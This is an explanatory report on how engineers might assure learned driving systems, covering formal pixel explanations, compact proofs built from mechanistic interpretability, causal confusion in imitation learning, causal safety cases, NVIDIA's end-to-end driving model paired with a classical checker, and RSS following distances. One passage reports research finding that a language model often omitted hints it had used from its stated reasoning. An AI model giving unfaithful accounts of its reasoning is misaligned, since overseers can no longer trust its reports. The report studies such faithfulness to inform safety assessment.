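For a car, misreading a "stop" sign as "no passing" is bad, but misreading it as "60 km/h" could be fatal. VeriX treats the two errors alike, so its explanation depends mostly on whichever wrong label is closest. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that lets the user name the dangerous label. ViTaX ranks pixels from most to least effect on that label's score, then finds the longest run from the top of the ranking that can vary by up to ε without the dangerous label overtaking the correct one. Letting more pixels vary can only make a mistake easier, so ViTaX can use a binary search, which takes about ten verifier calls for a 1,024-pixel image.

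In tests on small networks, ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 seconds per sign, while VeriX took 700 and 1,536 seconds. ViTaX also reported smaller sets of pixels, 121 against 472 for digits and 31 against 765 for signs. Wang and colleagues count the smaller sets as an advantage, but VeriX reports the pixels that must stay fixed, so a small set means that most of the picture can change. ViTaX reports the pixels that may change, so a set of 31 means that the proof covers changes to only those 31 pixels of a sign while the other 993 stay fixed.

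In one of the paper's comparisons, on a small network, an exact solver produced sets of 130 pixels on average and a faster, approximate solver produced sets of 111. The approximate solver certified fewer pixels because it could prove less, yet its explanations were better by the paper's measure.

A large ViTaX set therefore counts in favour of safety, and a small one is a warning. Wang and colleagues note that an empty set means the network is fragile at that picture. The tool could direct an engineer to the signs that are easiest to turn into "60 km/h". But its guarantee covers only the named label, so in the tests the same changes could still have turned "stop" into some third label.

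On larger networks for digits, with up to 694,000 parameters, ViTaX took about a minute per image. For these networks it used CP-Star, a solver from work on probabilistic robustness, so the result is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to the taxiing data. The sensitive pixels lay on the lines near the middle of the picture for a small shift in the output, and further ahead for a larger one.

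### Proving how often a whole network is right

Each of these explanations concerns one picture. Another approach is to explain the whole network and turn that explanation into a proof about every input. This builds on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their transformers had a single attention layer and only had to output the largest of *k* numbers.

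Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them and counting the correct answers proves its accuracy, but the proof is long, and each additional number makes it 64 times longer. Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof.

Roughly, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to into its output. In a simplified version, suppose the attention score rises by at least 5 from each number to the next larger one. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so each smaller number in the four-number input gets at most *e*⁻⁵ times the weight of the largest. The largest number therefore receives at least 1/(1 + 3*e*⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention. Suppose also that attending fully to a number adds 10 points to that number's output score and changes every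 other number's score by at most 1. Then, for any input, the right answer gets at least 9.78 points and any wrong answer gets at most about 1.18. A program completes the proof by checking 63 gaps between attention scores and a 64 × 64 table of copying effects, about 4,200 numbers in total, instead of running the network on all 16.8 million inputs.

The real networks were less tidy, so the proofs gave lower bounds on accuracy rather than certainty. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random starting points, with four values of *k*. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding matched the network more closely. Short proofs that left out much of the mechanism gave weak bounds.

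A proof tests an explanation in a way that a heat map does not. If an explanation of a network is wrong, a proof built on it will give a poor bound or none, however plausible the explanation sounds. Running the network on every input can also give a good bound but requires no understanding, so a good bound is evidence of understanding only when the proof is also short.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that no explanation covers. Each weight matrix consists of a simple pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise. The noise usually cancels out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. If the network multiplies four matrices and the remainder in each can add 10%, the worst-case error is 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), whereas random errors would typically come to about 20%. Calculating the remainders exactly makes the proof long, while bounding them makes its guarantee loose. Gross and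 colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key challenge.

Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a clock face. They treated each ReLU unit as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, which allowed them to bound the layer without checking every combination of inputs. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof based on their explanation took about a third as long as running every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It did not guarantee that accuracy for the other 55%, even though the task was known and the networks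 had a single hidden layer.

Researchers who study heuristic arguments would do without a proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for rules that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. An argument built on these rules could assume that noise cancels, as it usually does. It would give an assessor an estimate that further evidence could overturn, which is weaker than a proof about ACAS Xu.

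### What an assessor could use

None of this evidence shows that a decision is correct. Wu and colleagues point out that VeriX explains a prediction whether or not it is accurate. If a network labels a stop sign "60 km/h", VeriX will prove which pixels are enough to produce that label. Compact proofs do count correct answers, but only because "the largest of four numbers" is a complete specification. A programmer would do that task with one line of code instead of a network, and nobody has a similar specification for recognising pedestrians.

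A more modest claim made for these methods is that they let an assessor catch a network relying on the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses skin disease. A heat map might highlight only the lesion even though the diagnosis changes with the patient's skin tone. If skin tone is one of the inputs, a verified explanation that leaves it out proves that changing it within the stated range would not have changed this patient's diagnosis. If the explanation includes it, the attached counterexample shows the diagnosis changing. As the alarm example shows, a different order might have left out a different input, which limits how much an assessor can read into one explanation.

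An assessor with a specific worry like this can address it more directly, in the spirit of Bilodeau's advice, by using the verifier to check whether anything outside the sign can change the label. This takes one query per picture instead of the hundreds needed to find a minimal set of pixels. In VeriX's tests on small networks, a query took less than three seconds on average, although one that lets the whole background vary would be harder than most.

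If 3,000 randomly chosen pictures all pass, the 3/n rule gives the assessor 95% confidence that the background matters in at most one picture in 1,000. This holds for changes up to ε and pictures from the same source. Computing full explanations for 3,000 digits with the largest network De Palma and colleagues tried would take about five months on one machine.

Explanation size might also serve as a warning signal. Wu, Li and colleagues report that it helps to detect wrong predictions and pictures unlike the training data. It is useful because it needs no specification, but it is a statistical pattern and not a guarantee. Even FaVeX takes 14 to 48 seconds to compute an explanation for networks with 20 to 100 hidden units, which is too slow for a runtime monitor on a train but acceptable for a dermatologist.

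The case for ViTaX is that it concentrates effort where an error would do the most harm, as engineers do when they assign assurance levels. An assessor could require proofs for the few confusions that the hazard analysis rates as catastrophic and accept ordinary testing for the rest. Wang and colleagues say domain experts still need to try out such explanations, since nobody has yet shown that they help people validate a network.

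## Learned drivers that follow the wrong cause

VeriX can prove that a network's decision depends on a certain patch of pixels, but a person still has to judge whether that patch is a good reason for the decision. In a car, the patch might show a dashboard light. To explain how a network comes to depend on such a light, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two identical networks that learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. One receives pictures of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same pictures with the dashboard blacked out. Both reproduce the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road.

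The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings the light is usually on when the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when it sees the light. Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures a second, the light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking in the one before, and the driver brakes 100 times in an hour for two seconds each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first picture after the driver starts braking and the first after the driver stops, which is 200 errors in 72,000 pictures, or 99.7% accuracy. But the rule fails every time the driver starts to brake, and a car that followed it would never brake, because its own light comes on only after it has braked.

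Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because a human operates the brake in those too. On the road, the network operates the brake, and therefore the light, so its own actions cause a distribution shift.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five standard control tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions, one in which the network saw the usual inputs and one in which it also saw the expert's previous action. The previous action, which plays the part of the brake light, appeared either as an extra number or as a small digit on the game screen.

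All the networks predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they performed the tasks, the networks with the usual inputs approached the expert's score as the number of recordings grew. Those that also saw the previous action needed far more recordings or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the digit predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

For driving, the paper relies on an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. They trained two identical networks to copy a driver from an overhead view, and also gave one of them the car's past positions.

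| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Past positions show whether the car was already slowing or turning, so a network can use them as it would use the brake light. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. But the spreads are wide, and the table shows a symptom without establishing that the network was copying its own past actions. De Haan and colleagues also report that Codevilla and colleagues have since confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving.

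The symptom is still useful to an assessor. If adding an input improves a network's results on recordings but worsens its closed-loop driving, that input is probably misleading the network. Developers can check any suspicious input by training a second network without it and comparing how the two drive in a simulator.

### Seeing the light and switching it on

A structural causal model precisely distinguishes causation from correlation. It consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes, and random terms for everything the model leaves out. Its causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

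In the brake light example, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* treats the previous situation and action as the common cause of the light and the next action. Two later works, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), trace the cause one step further back, to a hazard on the road that makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light. A common cause of two variables is called a confounder.

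A small model with invented numbers shows its effect. A hazard *H* is present in 10% of situations and lasts for two successive moments. At each moment the driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard, and with probability 0.1 if there is none, perhaps for a bend. The light *L* is on at the second moment if the driver braked at the first, and *B* is braking at the second moment. In 1,000 situations, the expected counts are:

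| | Situations | Light on | Light on, braking | Light off | Light off, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 100 | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| No hazard | 900 | 90 | 9 | 810 | 81 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 90 | 820 | 90 |

The driver brakes in 90 of the 180 situations with the light on, so P(*B* | *L* on) = 0.5. With the light off, the driver brakes in 90 of 820, or 0.11. The light is therefore very informative for a network trained to copy the driver.

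The do-operator, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. The expression do(*L* on) removes the function that normally determines the light and leaves all the others unchanged, as if a mechanic had wired the lamp straight to the battery. The light is now on in all 1,000 situations. The hazards are where they were, and the driver still brakes in 90 of the 100 situations with a hazard and 90 of the 900 without, so P(*B* | do(*L* on)) = 180/1,000 = 0.18. Setting the light to off gives 0.18 as well. Written out, the two calculations are

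P(*B* | *L* on) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(*B* | do(*L* on)) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

They differ only in the probability of a hazard. Seeing the light on raises that probability from 10% to 50%, but switching it on leaves it at 10%.

De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model which correctly predicts the expert's action for every such do-question must have the right causes. A tester can also apply a do-question to the network by editing a lit lamp into recorded pictures and checking whether the network brakes more often. This is more reliable than relying on a driving model's own explanation, which could mention the pedestrian when the model was reacting to the lamp.

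### Finding the causes by trial

The paper's remedy is to search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. Each input may be a cause or a distraction, so *n* inputs give 2^*n* candidate sets. That makes 8 for MountainCar with three inputs, 16,384 for Hopper with 14, and about a billion for Pong, where a separate network first compresses each picture into 30 numbers.

1. The researchers train one network for all the candidates together. At each training step they hide a random selection of inputs and mark which ones are hidden.
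2. They choose a candidate set, let the network perform the task with only those inputs, and record the score.
3. From the scores so far, they fit one weight per input, which estimates how much the score rises when the network can see that input. They favour inputs with high weights in the next trial.
4. After a number of trials they keep the most probable set.

The intervention happens in the second step, when the network acts for itself. The previous action then no longer carries information about what the expert saw, so a network that depends on it scores badly. When an expert is available, researchers can instead find the situations in which the candidates disagree most and ask what the expert would do there.

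On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of trials, the search found the correct inputs and performed nearly as well as a network that had never seen the distraction. A rival method, GAIL, needed about 1,500 trials to do as well on Hopper. In the Atari games, the search improved all three networks and completely removed the digit's effect in Pong and UpNDown. Asking the expert did not work for these games, probably because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

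The method also needs each input to represent a single thing. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each was a mixture of all three, the score fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trials, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. A camera image is an extreme case, because no single pixel represents the pedestrian.

None of this guarantees how a car will behave. The paper reports that its remedy has been tested only in simpler synthetic settings. The search also has to run bad candidates to reject them, which for a car means running them in a simulator. A later method, *GABRIL* (2025), uses human gaze to steer training away from misleading inputs. That may produce a better driver, but an assessor would still need a separate test to know whether it had worked.

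### Robust behaviour implies a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a much more general connection between adapting to change and knowing causes. Their agent makes a decision with partial information and receives a score, called utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift changes one variable in the environment without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, moving an object a set distance or adding noise. The agent's regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule.

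The theorem applies to an agent whose regret is at most δ under every such shift and every random mixture of them. An observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. Each probability in the model is off by at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof is constructive, as a small example shows. A system warns drivers of ice. It scores 1 if it warns when there is ice or stays silent when there is none, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know *p*, the probability of ice when there is frost, but can see only whether the system warns. The observer tells the system that there will be frost with probability *q*, and that otherwise a heated road surface will prevent ice. The probability of ice is then *qp*, and an optimal system warns when this exceeds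 one half. If the system starts warning when *q* passes 0.625, then 0.625*p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8.

Now suppose the system's regret can be as high as 0.1. If the probability of ice is *r*, the wrong choice has a regret of |2*r* − 1|, so the system may start warning anywhere between *r* = 0.45 and *r* = 0.55. The observer's estimate of *p* can then be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. If frost changed the probability by a few points, the effect would be undetectable within that range, and Richens and Everitt accordingly find that the reconstruction can miss weak causal links. In larger environments, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each and measured how its errors depended on the regret.

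They also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to work out the best decision under any shift. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. This supports Meyer-Vitali's view that causal models carry over to unfamiliar situations, on the condition that the model is right.

### What the theorem assumes, and what it leaves out

The agent has to cope with shifts in every variable that matters, including those it cannot observe. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This is unrealistic but matters little, because an agent that copes without knowing could also cope if it knew. The best decision must also depend on the environment, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The theorem does not hold in a few environments whose numbers happen to cancel exactly.

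A more serious restriction for vehicles is that the decision must not change the environment in ways that affect the utility. Steering a car violates this condition, unlike classifying a picture. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate it elsewhere with an autonomous car whose movements affect traffic and the behaviour of other drivers.

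That illustration comes from a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025). According to the paper, the reconstruction requires an agent that decides perfectly under every shift, the full utility function with all its variables, and knowledge of the variables immediately connected to the decision. A car's utility function would have to state how good every outcome on the road is, which is close to the written specification that nobody has.

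Even with these inputs, a certifier would gain little from the reconstruction, because the theorem starts from an agent that is known to perform well under every shift, which is what the certifier is trying to establish. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals in an environment they fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though a random agent yields a less accurate model.

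The LessWrong essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the phrase "world model". The theorem is about behaviour, so it does not show that the agent uses the reconstructed model internally. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the observer asks about. An observer who asked a doctor about blood pressure and salt could obtain a different model from one who asked the same doctor about diet and life expectancy. On this reading, the theorem does not imply that some part of the network contains a causal graph that an inspector could find and check. Richens and Everitt do argue that people could extract interpretable models from capable controllers, but they leave efficient methods to future work.

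The theorem is more useful in reverse, as a guarantee that a network that has a causal relation badly wrong will perform badly under some shift. Evidence of such an error therefore gives testers reason to look for a failing case. The theorem also limits what developers can claim. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier whose training data are equally consistent with the label causing the features and the features causing the label. No training method can make this classifier robust to all shifts unless something else in the data or design determines the direction of causation. A developer who promises such robustness should therefore be able to explain how that direction was determined.

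### Causal models of how accidents happen

Other researchers use causal models to organise the safety case, without changing the network. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts a standard account of how faults lead to failures to trained components. For the brake light, Burton's chain would run as follows.

1. Cause: in the training recordings, the light usually accompanies braking.
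2. Insufficiency: the network depends on the light.
3. Triggering condition: a pedestrian steps out while the light is off.
4. Error: the network does not call for the brakes.
5. Failure: nothing later in the system corrects the error, and the car drives on.

Burton, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, states the safety requirement as a contract but does not expect anyone to prove that a realistic system meets it. Developers instead aim for a sufficiently low failure rate, which they infer from four kinds of evidence: the measured failure rate of the whole system, tests of the network for particular weaknesses, measurements of how many errors the checks during operation catch, and improvements to the design and training data.

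The chain connects each piece of evidence to the weakness it addresses. In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector, accidental correlations in the training data can cause false alarms, and checks during operation can catch many of these alarms. A plausibility check overlooks missed pedestrians, so detecting them requires another measure, such as a comparison with data from another sensor.

Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 2% of cases and misses a pedestrian in 0.2%. A check removes 99% of the false alarms and a radar comparison catches 80% of the misses, leaving 0.02% false alarms and 0.04% missed pedestrians. If retraining doubles the detector's false alarms and halves its misses, its raw error rate rises from 2.2% to 4.1%, but missed pedestrians fall to 0.02% of cases after the radar comparison. The safer detector would therefore score worse on the usual accuracy measure.

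The weak point is the step from the evidence to the failure rate. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible, and says that justifying it will require both engineering judgement and measured correlations. His example contains no measurements, so it shows how to arrange an argument but not whether any real detector would pass. He proposed that ISO PAS 8800, a document on machine learning in road vehicles then in preparation, should refer to this kind of causal model.

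Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), mostly from the German Aerospace Center, model the traffic itself in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*. They look for factors that make traffic situations more dangerous. For each factor, they ask what brings it about, how strongly it affects the danger, how much of the measured danger it explains, and how far a given safety rule reduces that danger.

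Their main example is low friction between tyre and road, meaning a coefficient of 0.4 or less. They measure danger by how much braking or steering a situation demands relative to what the car can deliver. A car travelling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 25 metres ahead must slow at 3.9 m/s² to stop in time. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tyres can provide 7.8 m/s², so the ratio is 0.49. With a coefficient of 0.3, they can provide only 2.9 m/s², so the ratio is 1.31 and braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

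But human drivers slow down on ice. At 30 km/h the same obstacle requires braking at only 1.4 m/s², and the ratio on the icy road is 0.47, slightly lower than on the dry road at 50 km/h. Recordings of careful drivers could therefore make ice look harmless, even though an automated car that did not slow down would be in serious danger. An analyst has to ask what low friction does when the speed stays the same, which is a do-question.

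Koopmann and colleagues treat safety rules as interventions too. One of their examples forbids the car to operate when rainfall is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. The model predicts how much this rule reduces how often low friction occurs or the effect it has. A general rule, such as always keeping five metres from other road users, might also lower the average danger, but a safety case could not use it to show that the car can deal with ice. The freezing-rain rule would not cover ice left by an earlier shower. Asking what causes low friction should reveal this gap.

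They overstate the case when they write that a car with such rules "inherits a causal understanding of traffic". The rules limit where and how the car drives, but the understanding remains with the engineers. A car could comply with every rule, and have a thorough safety case on Burton's pattern, while its network still braked in response to the brake light. This separation helps certifiers, because people can review a graph of road hazards without examining the network.

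### Who draws the arrows

An objection to all these uses of causal models is that data often cannot show which graph is right. If nobody had recorded the hazards in the brake-light example, only the bottom row of the table would remain. A model in which the light itself makes the driver brake, with probability 0.5 when it is on and 0.11 when it is off, reproduces that row exactly, so more recordings of the same kind could not show which model is right. But this model predicts that switching the light on leads to braking half the time, while the hazard model predicts 18%.

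In this example, recording the hazards shows that the brake light gives no further information about whether the driver will brake. The driver brakes 90% of the time when there is a hazard and 10% of the time when there is none, whether the light is on or off. But someone first had to think of recording hazards, and a camera cannot record some causes. If a driver brakes because of a siren, the brake light may be the only sign of the siren in the image, and choosing among the recorded inputs will not reveal the true cause.

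Even complete records can be misleading. De Haan and colleagues applied a standard test for causes to MountainCar. Under this test, an input counts as a cause if it still gives information about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. They measured this information in bits.

| Input | Information about the action | Once the previous situation and action are known |
|---|---|---|
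| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (distraction) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

By this test none of the inputs is a cause, though the distraction comes closest. The car's previous position, speed and action exactly determine its current position and speed, so the current values add no information even though the expert relies on them. Much of a vehicle's behaviour follows from its previous state in the same way.

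Engineers can test whether a network's braking depends on the dashboard light by editing its inputs and running it in a simulator as often as they like, so they do not have to rely on recordings. They need judgement only to decide that the light is a bad reason to brake, which few would dispute. Experiments are harder for questions about the road, and the simulator already contains its developers' assumptions about what causes what.

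Koopmann and colleagues answer that a graph at least makes those assumptions explicit. Each missing arrow in a causal graph is an assumption that one variable has no direct influence on another, whereas an arrow means only that it may, so reviewers know which assumptions to challenge. The team also proposes measuring how well a graph explains the factor in question and the resulting danger, and setting thresholds it must meet before use. These measures can show that a graph is incomplete, but they cannot prove that every arrow is correct.

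Safety engineers already rely on expert judgement to list hazards and draw fault trees, so a certifier would not reject a causal graph just because it depends on such judgement. The judgement is harder to defend when an algorithm proposes the variables as well as the arrows. D'Elia (2025) plans to do this for automated freight terminals in *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, a doctoral proposal that has no results yet. The method would extract meaningful quantities from raw data, learn a causal graph of them from data and background knowledge, and then derive equations. In one of the proposal's examples, trains leave late when there are many trucks, and the model has to determine whether the trucks or slow cranes cause the delay. A terminal operator could test this by adding a crane for a week, but for many road hazards the equivalent experiment would put people in danger.

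## Road vehicles that pair an end-to-end model with a separate safety system

Nobody can yet rule out that a learned driving model brakes, or fails to brake, for the wrong reason. One response is to let the model drive while a second system checks its plans and can replace them, as in a car built by NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz. How much this helps a certifier depends on whether the second system can catch the model's mistakes without being vulnerable to the same causes of error.

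### Separate modules or a single network

In a modular driving system, a perception module finds lanes and road users, a prediction module estimates where the road users will go, and a planning module chooses a trajectory. Engineers can test each module separately, for example by counting how often perception misses a pedestrian at 50 metres. After a failure, they can usually tell from the logs which module was wrong. The points where modules exchange data are also well suited to contracts.

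The modules also discard information. If the perception module outputs only "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, standing at the kerb", the planner cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone. Ksenia Se, who interviewed NVIDIA's automotive chief for the newsletter Turing Post, writes that modular designs compress the scene too early and struggle with rare situations that involve more than one module.

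An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network, trained mostly on recordings of human drivers, that turns camera images into a trajectory. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers argue that this removes the hand-designed interfaces and lets the whole system improve as the data grow. But they concede that such networks remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations, for which there are few recordings.

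Safety engineers object that an end-to-end network has no internal stage for which they can specify a requirement. If it steers towards a pedestrian, they can't tell from its output whether it failed to detect her or got her speed wrong. Developers can therefore only test the complete car, which is as impractical as testing complete aircraft. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, estimated in 2017 that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes at most one death per billion hours of driving.

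### NVIDIA's two stacks in a Mercedes

The chip maker NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its driving software, DRIVE AV, would debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's automotive chief, gave Se the example of an American junction with a "no right on red" sign. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety programme, suggests the following order of events at that junction.

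1. The sensor data and the navigation route go to both systems.
2. The end-to-end network sees a gap in the traffic and proposes to turn right.
3. The modular system runs its own perception, prediction and planning. It detects the sign and the red light, and plans to wait.
4. A checking stage passes the network's plan to the steering and brakes only if the plan satisfies the safety rules. Here it does not, so the car follows the fallback plan and waits.

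The certificates cover much less than the whole system. According to the brief, TÜV SÜD, a German testing body, certified NVIDIA's development process and its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to the strictest level of ISO 26262. TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE components against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. Both assessments concern the platform that runs the driving programs. NVIDIA also calls its perception and planning stack "safety-certified", but a certificate for an operating system or a process is no evidence that the perception program finds pedestrians. The classical stack probably also uses neural networks to interpret camera images. If so, the checker and the model it checks lack the same specification.

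Mercedes sells the city function as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. Customers in China have had it since the new CLA went on sale there, but Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, a company page updated in November 2026, names the Chinese firm Momenta as the partner for that market. The Chinese cars are therefore not evidence about NVIDIA's design. The same page gives the first half of 2027 for Germany and the United States. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reports that selected owners in California get early access from December 2026, and La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, reports a similar programme for Stuttgart and Munich. (La Rocco also describes the North American launch as already complete, which does not fit Mercedes' own timetable.)

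In every market it is a Level 2 system on the scale set by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. La Rocco points out that "Level 2++", which NVIDIA and Mercedes have used in publicity, is not a standard term.

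Mercedes already had a Level 3 system, DRIVE PILOT, which could drive without human supervision. In June 2023 the California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle authority, permitted Mercedes to offer it on designated highways. WardsAuto reports that DRIVE PILOT was restricted to 40 mph and to California and Nevada, and that Mercedes moved to Level 2 after reassessing American regulation and what customers valued. The Level 2 successor is far more capable but needs a person to supervise it.

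### Reasons written beside the trajectory

NVIDIA's end-to-end Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce text and a trajectory. Before each trajectory, the model writes a "chain of causation", a short statement such as "stop because the car ahead has stopped". NVIDIA's *LLM Info* says these statements make driving decisions "auditable for safety validation".

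*Alpamayo-R1* describes how annotators produced the training examples from 20-second recordings of human driving.

1. They find the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car starts to brake or swerve.
2. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and list what could have influenced the driver, such as a red light or a cyclist.
3. They watch the next six seconds and choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering.
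4. They write a sentence that links the decision to causes from the second step. If nothing visible explains it, they mark the cause as unobserved.

The second step prevents annotators from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen, a fault in earlier datasets. People did about a tenth of the labelling, and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 did the rest by a similar procedure.

GPT-5 assessed the quality of the labels by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human judgement 92% of the time. The structured statements scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 was also one of the labelling models, so this comparison may overstate the labels' quality.

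A more basic limit is that nobody asked the drivers why they braked. The labels are reasons an observer would find sensible, and the network learns to write reasons of that kind. If a driver braked for a siren while a cyclist was in view, an annotator may well have written "cyclist".

The model that also produced reasons planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These reductions are relative, but a safety case needs absolute rates. A 35% reduction could mean going from 20 departures per thousand runs to 13, or from two to 1.3. A last stage of training rewarded the model for good reasons, good trajectories and agreement between the two. It raised the quality of the reasons by 45%, as judged by another language model, and their consistency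 with the trajectories by 37%.

A stated reason can be consistent with an action without having produced it. Both come from the same images, so the model may write "pedestrian" and brake in response to the same pixels, even if the braking doesn't depend on the sentence. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the part that computes the trajectory reads the processed images and the car's recent motion as well as the sentence, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same arrangement. One small camera picture takes up 160 units of the model's input, while a sentence takes up perhaps 30, so the trajectory part has plenty to act on without the sentence.

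The better driving scores also do not show that the network uses the causes it names. Learning to name causes could improve how it processes images, and the car would then drive better even if the network ignored what it wrote.

An experiment could settle whether the model's stated reason explains its driving. Testers would keep the images fixed, replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "continue, the road is clear", and see whether the trajectory changes. They would also remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the sentence changes. In the first test, a car that obeyed the false sentence would run the pedestrian over. A safe car has to act on what its cameras show even when its stated reason is wrong, and the better it does so, the less an assessor can learn about its action from that reason.

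Results for language models are a reason for caution about a driving model's explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Se likewise considers it an open question how much of a driving model's explanation is faithful.

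It is also unclear whether any customer's car will write out reasons for its driving. The Alpamayo page quoted above calls the models "cloud-side teacher models", meaning that developers use them to train smaller networks for vehicles, and The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes the newest one the same way. But NVIDIA's DRIVE AV page describes Alpamayo as deployed on the end-to-end stack. Perhaps both are true, and the car runs a smaller network trained with Alpamayo. Evidence about the teacher would then apply only partly to the smaller network, which assessors would have to test separately.

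### A following distance that anyone can calculate

A checker is much easier to assure if its rules are short and explicit. The best-known set for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the 2017 Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. RSS expresses five common-sense duties mathematically: keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another. No car can guarantee that others will never hit it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua prove that there would be no collisions if every car followed the rules.

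For the following distance, RSS assumes the worst plausible case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates throughout that time, and then brakes only moderately. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *v*f² / 2*B*,

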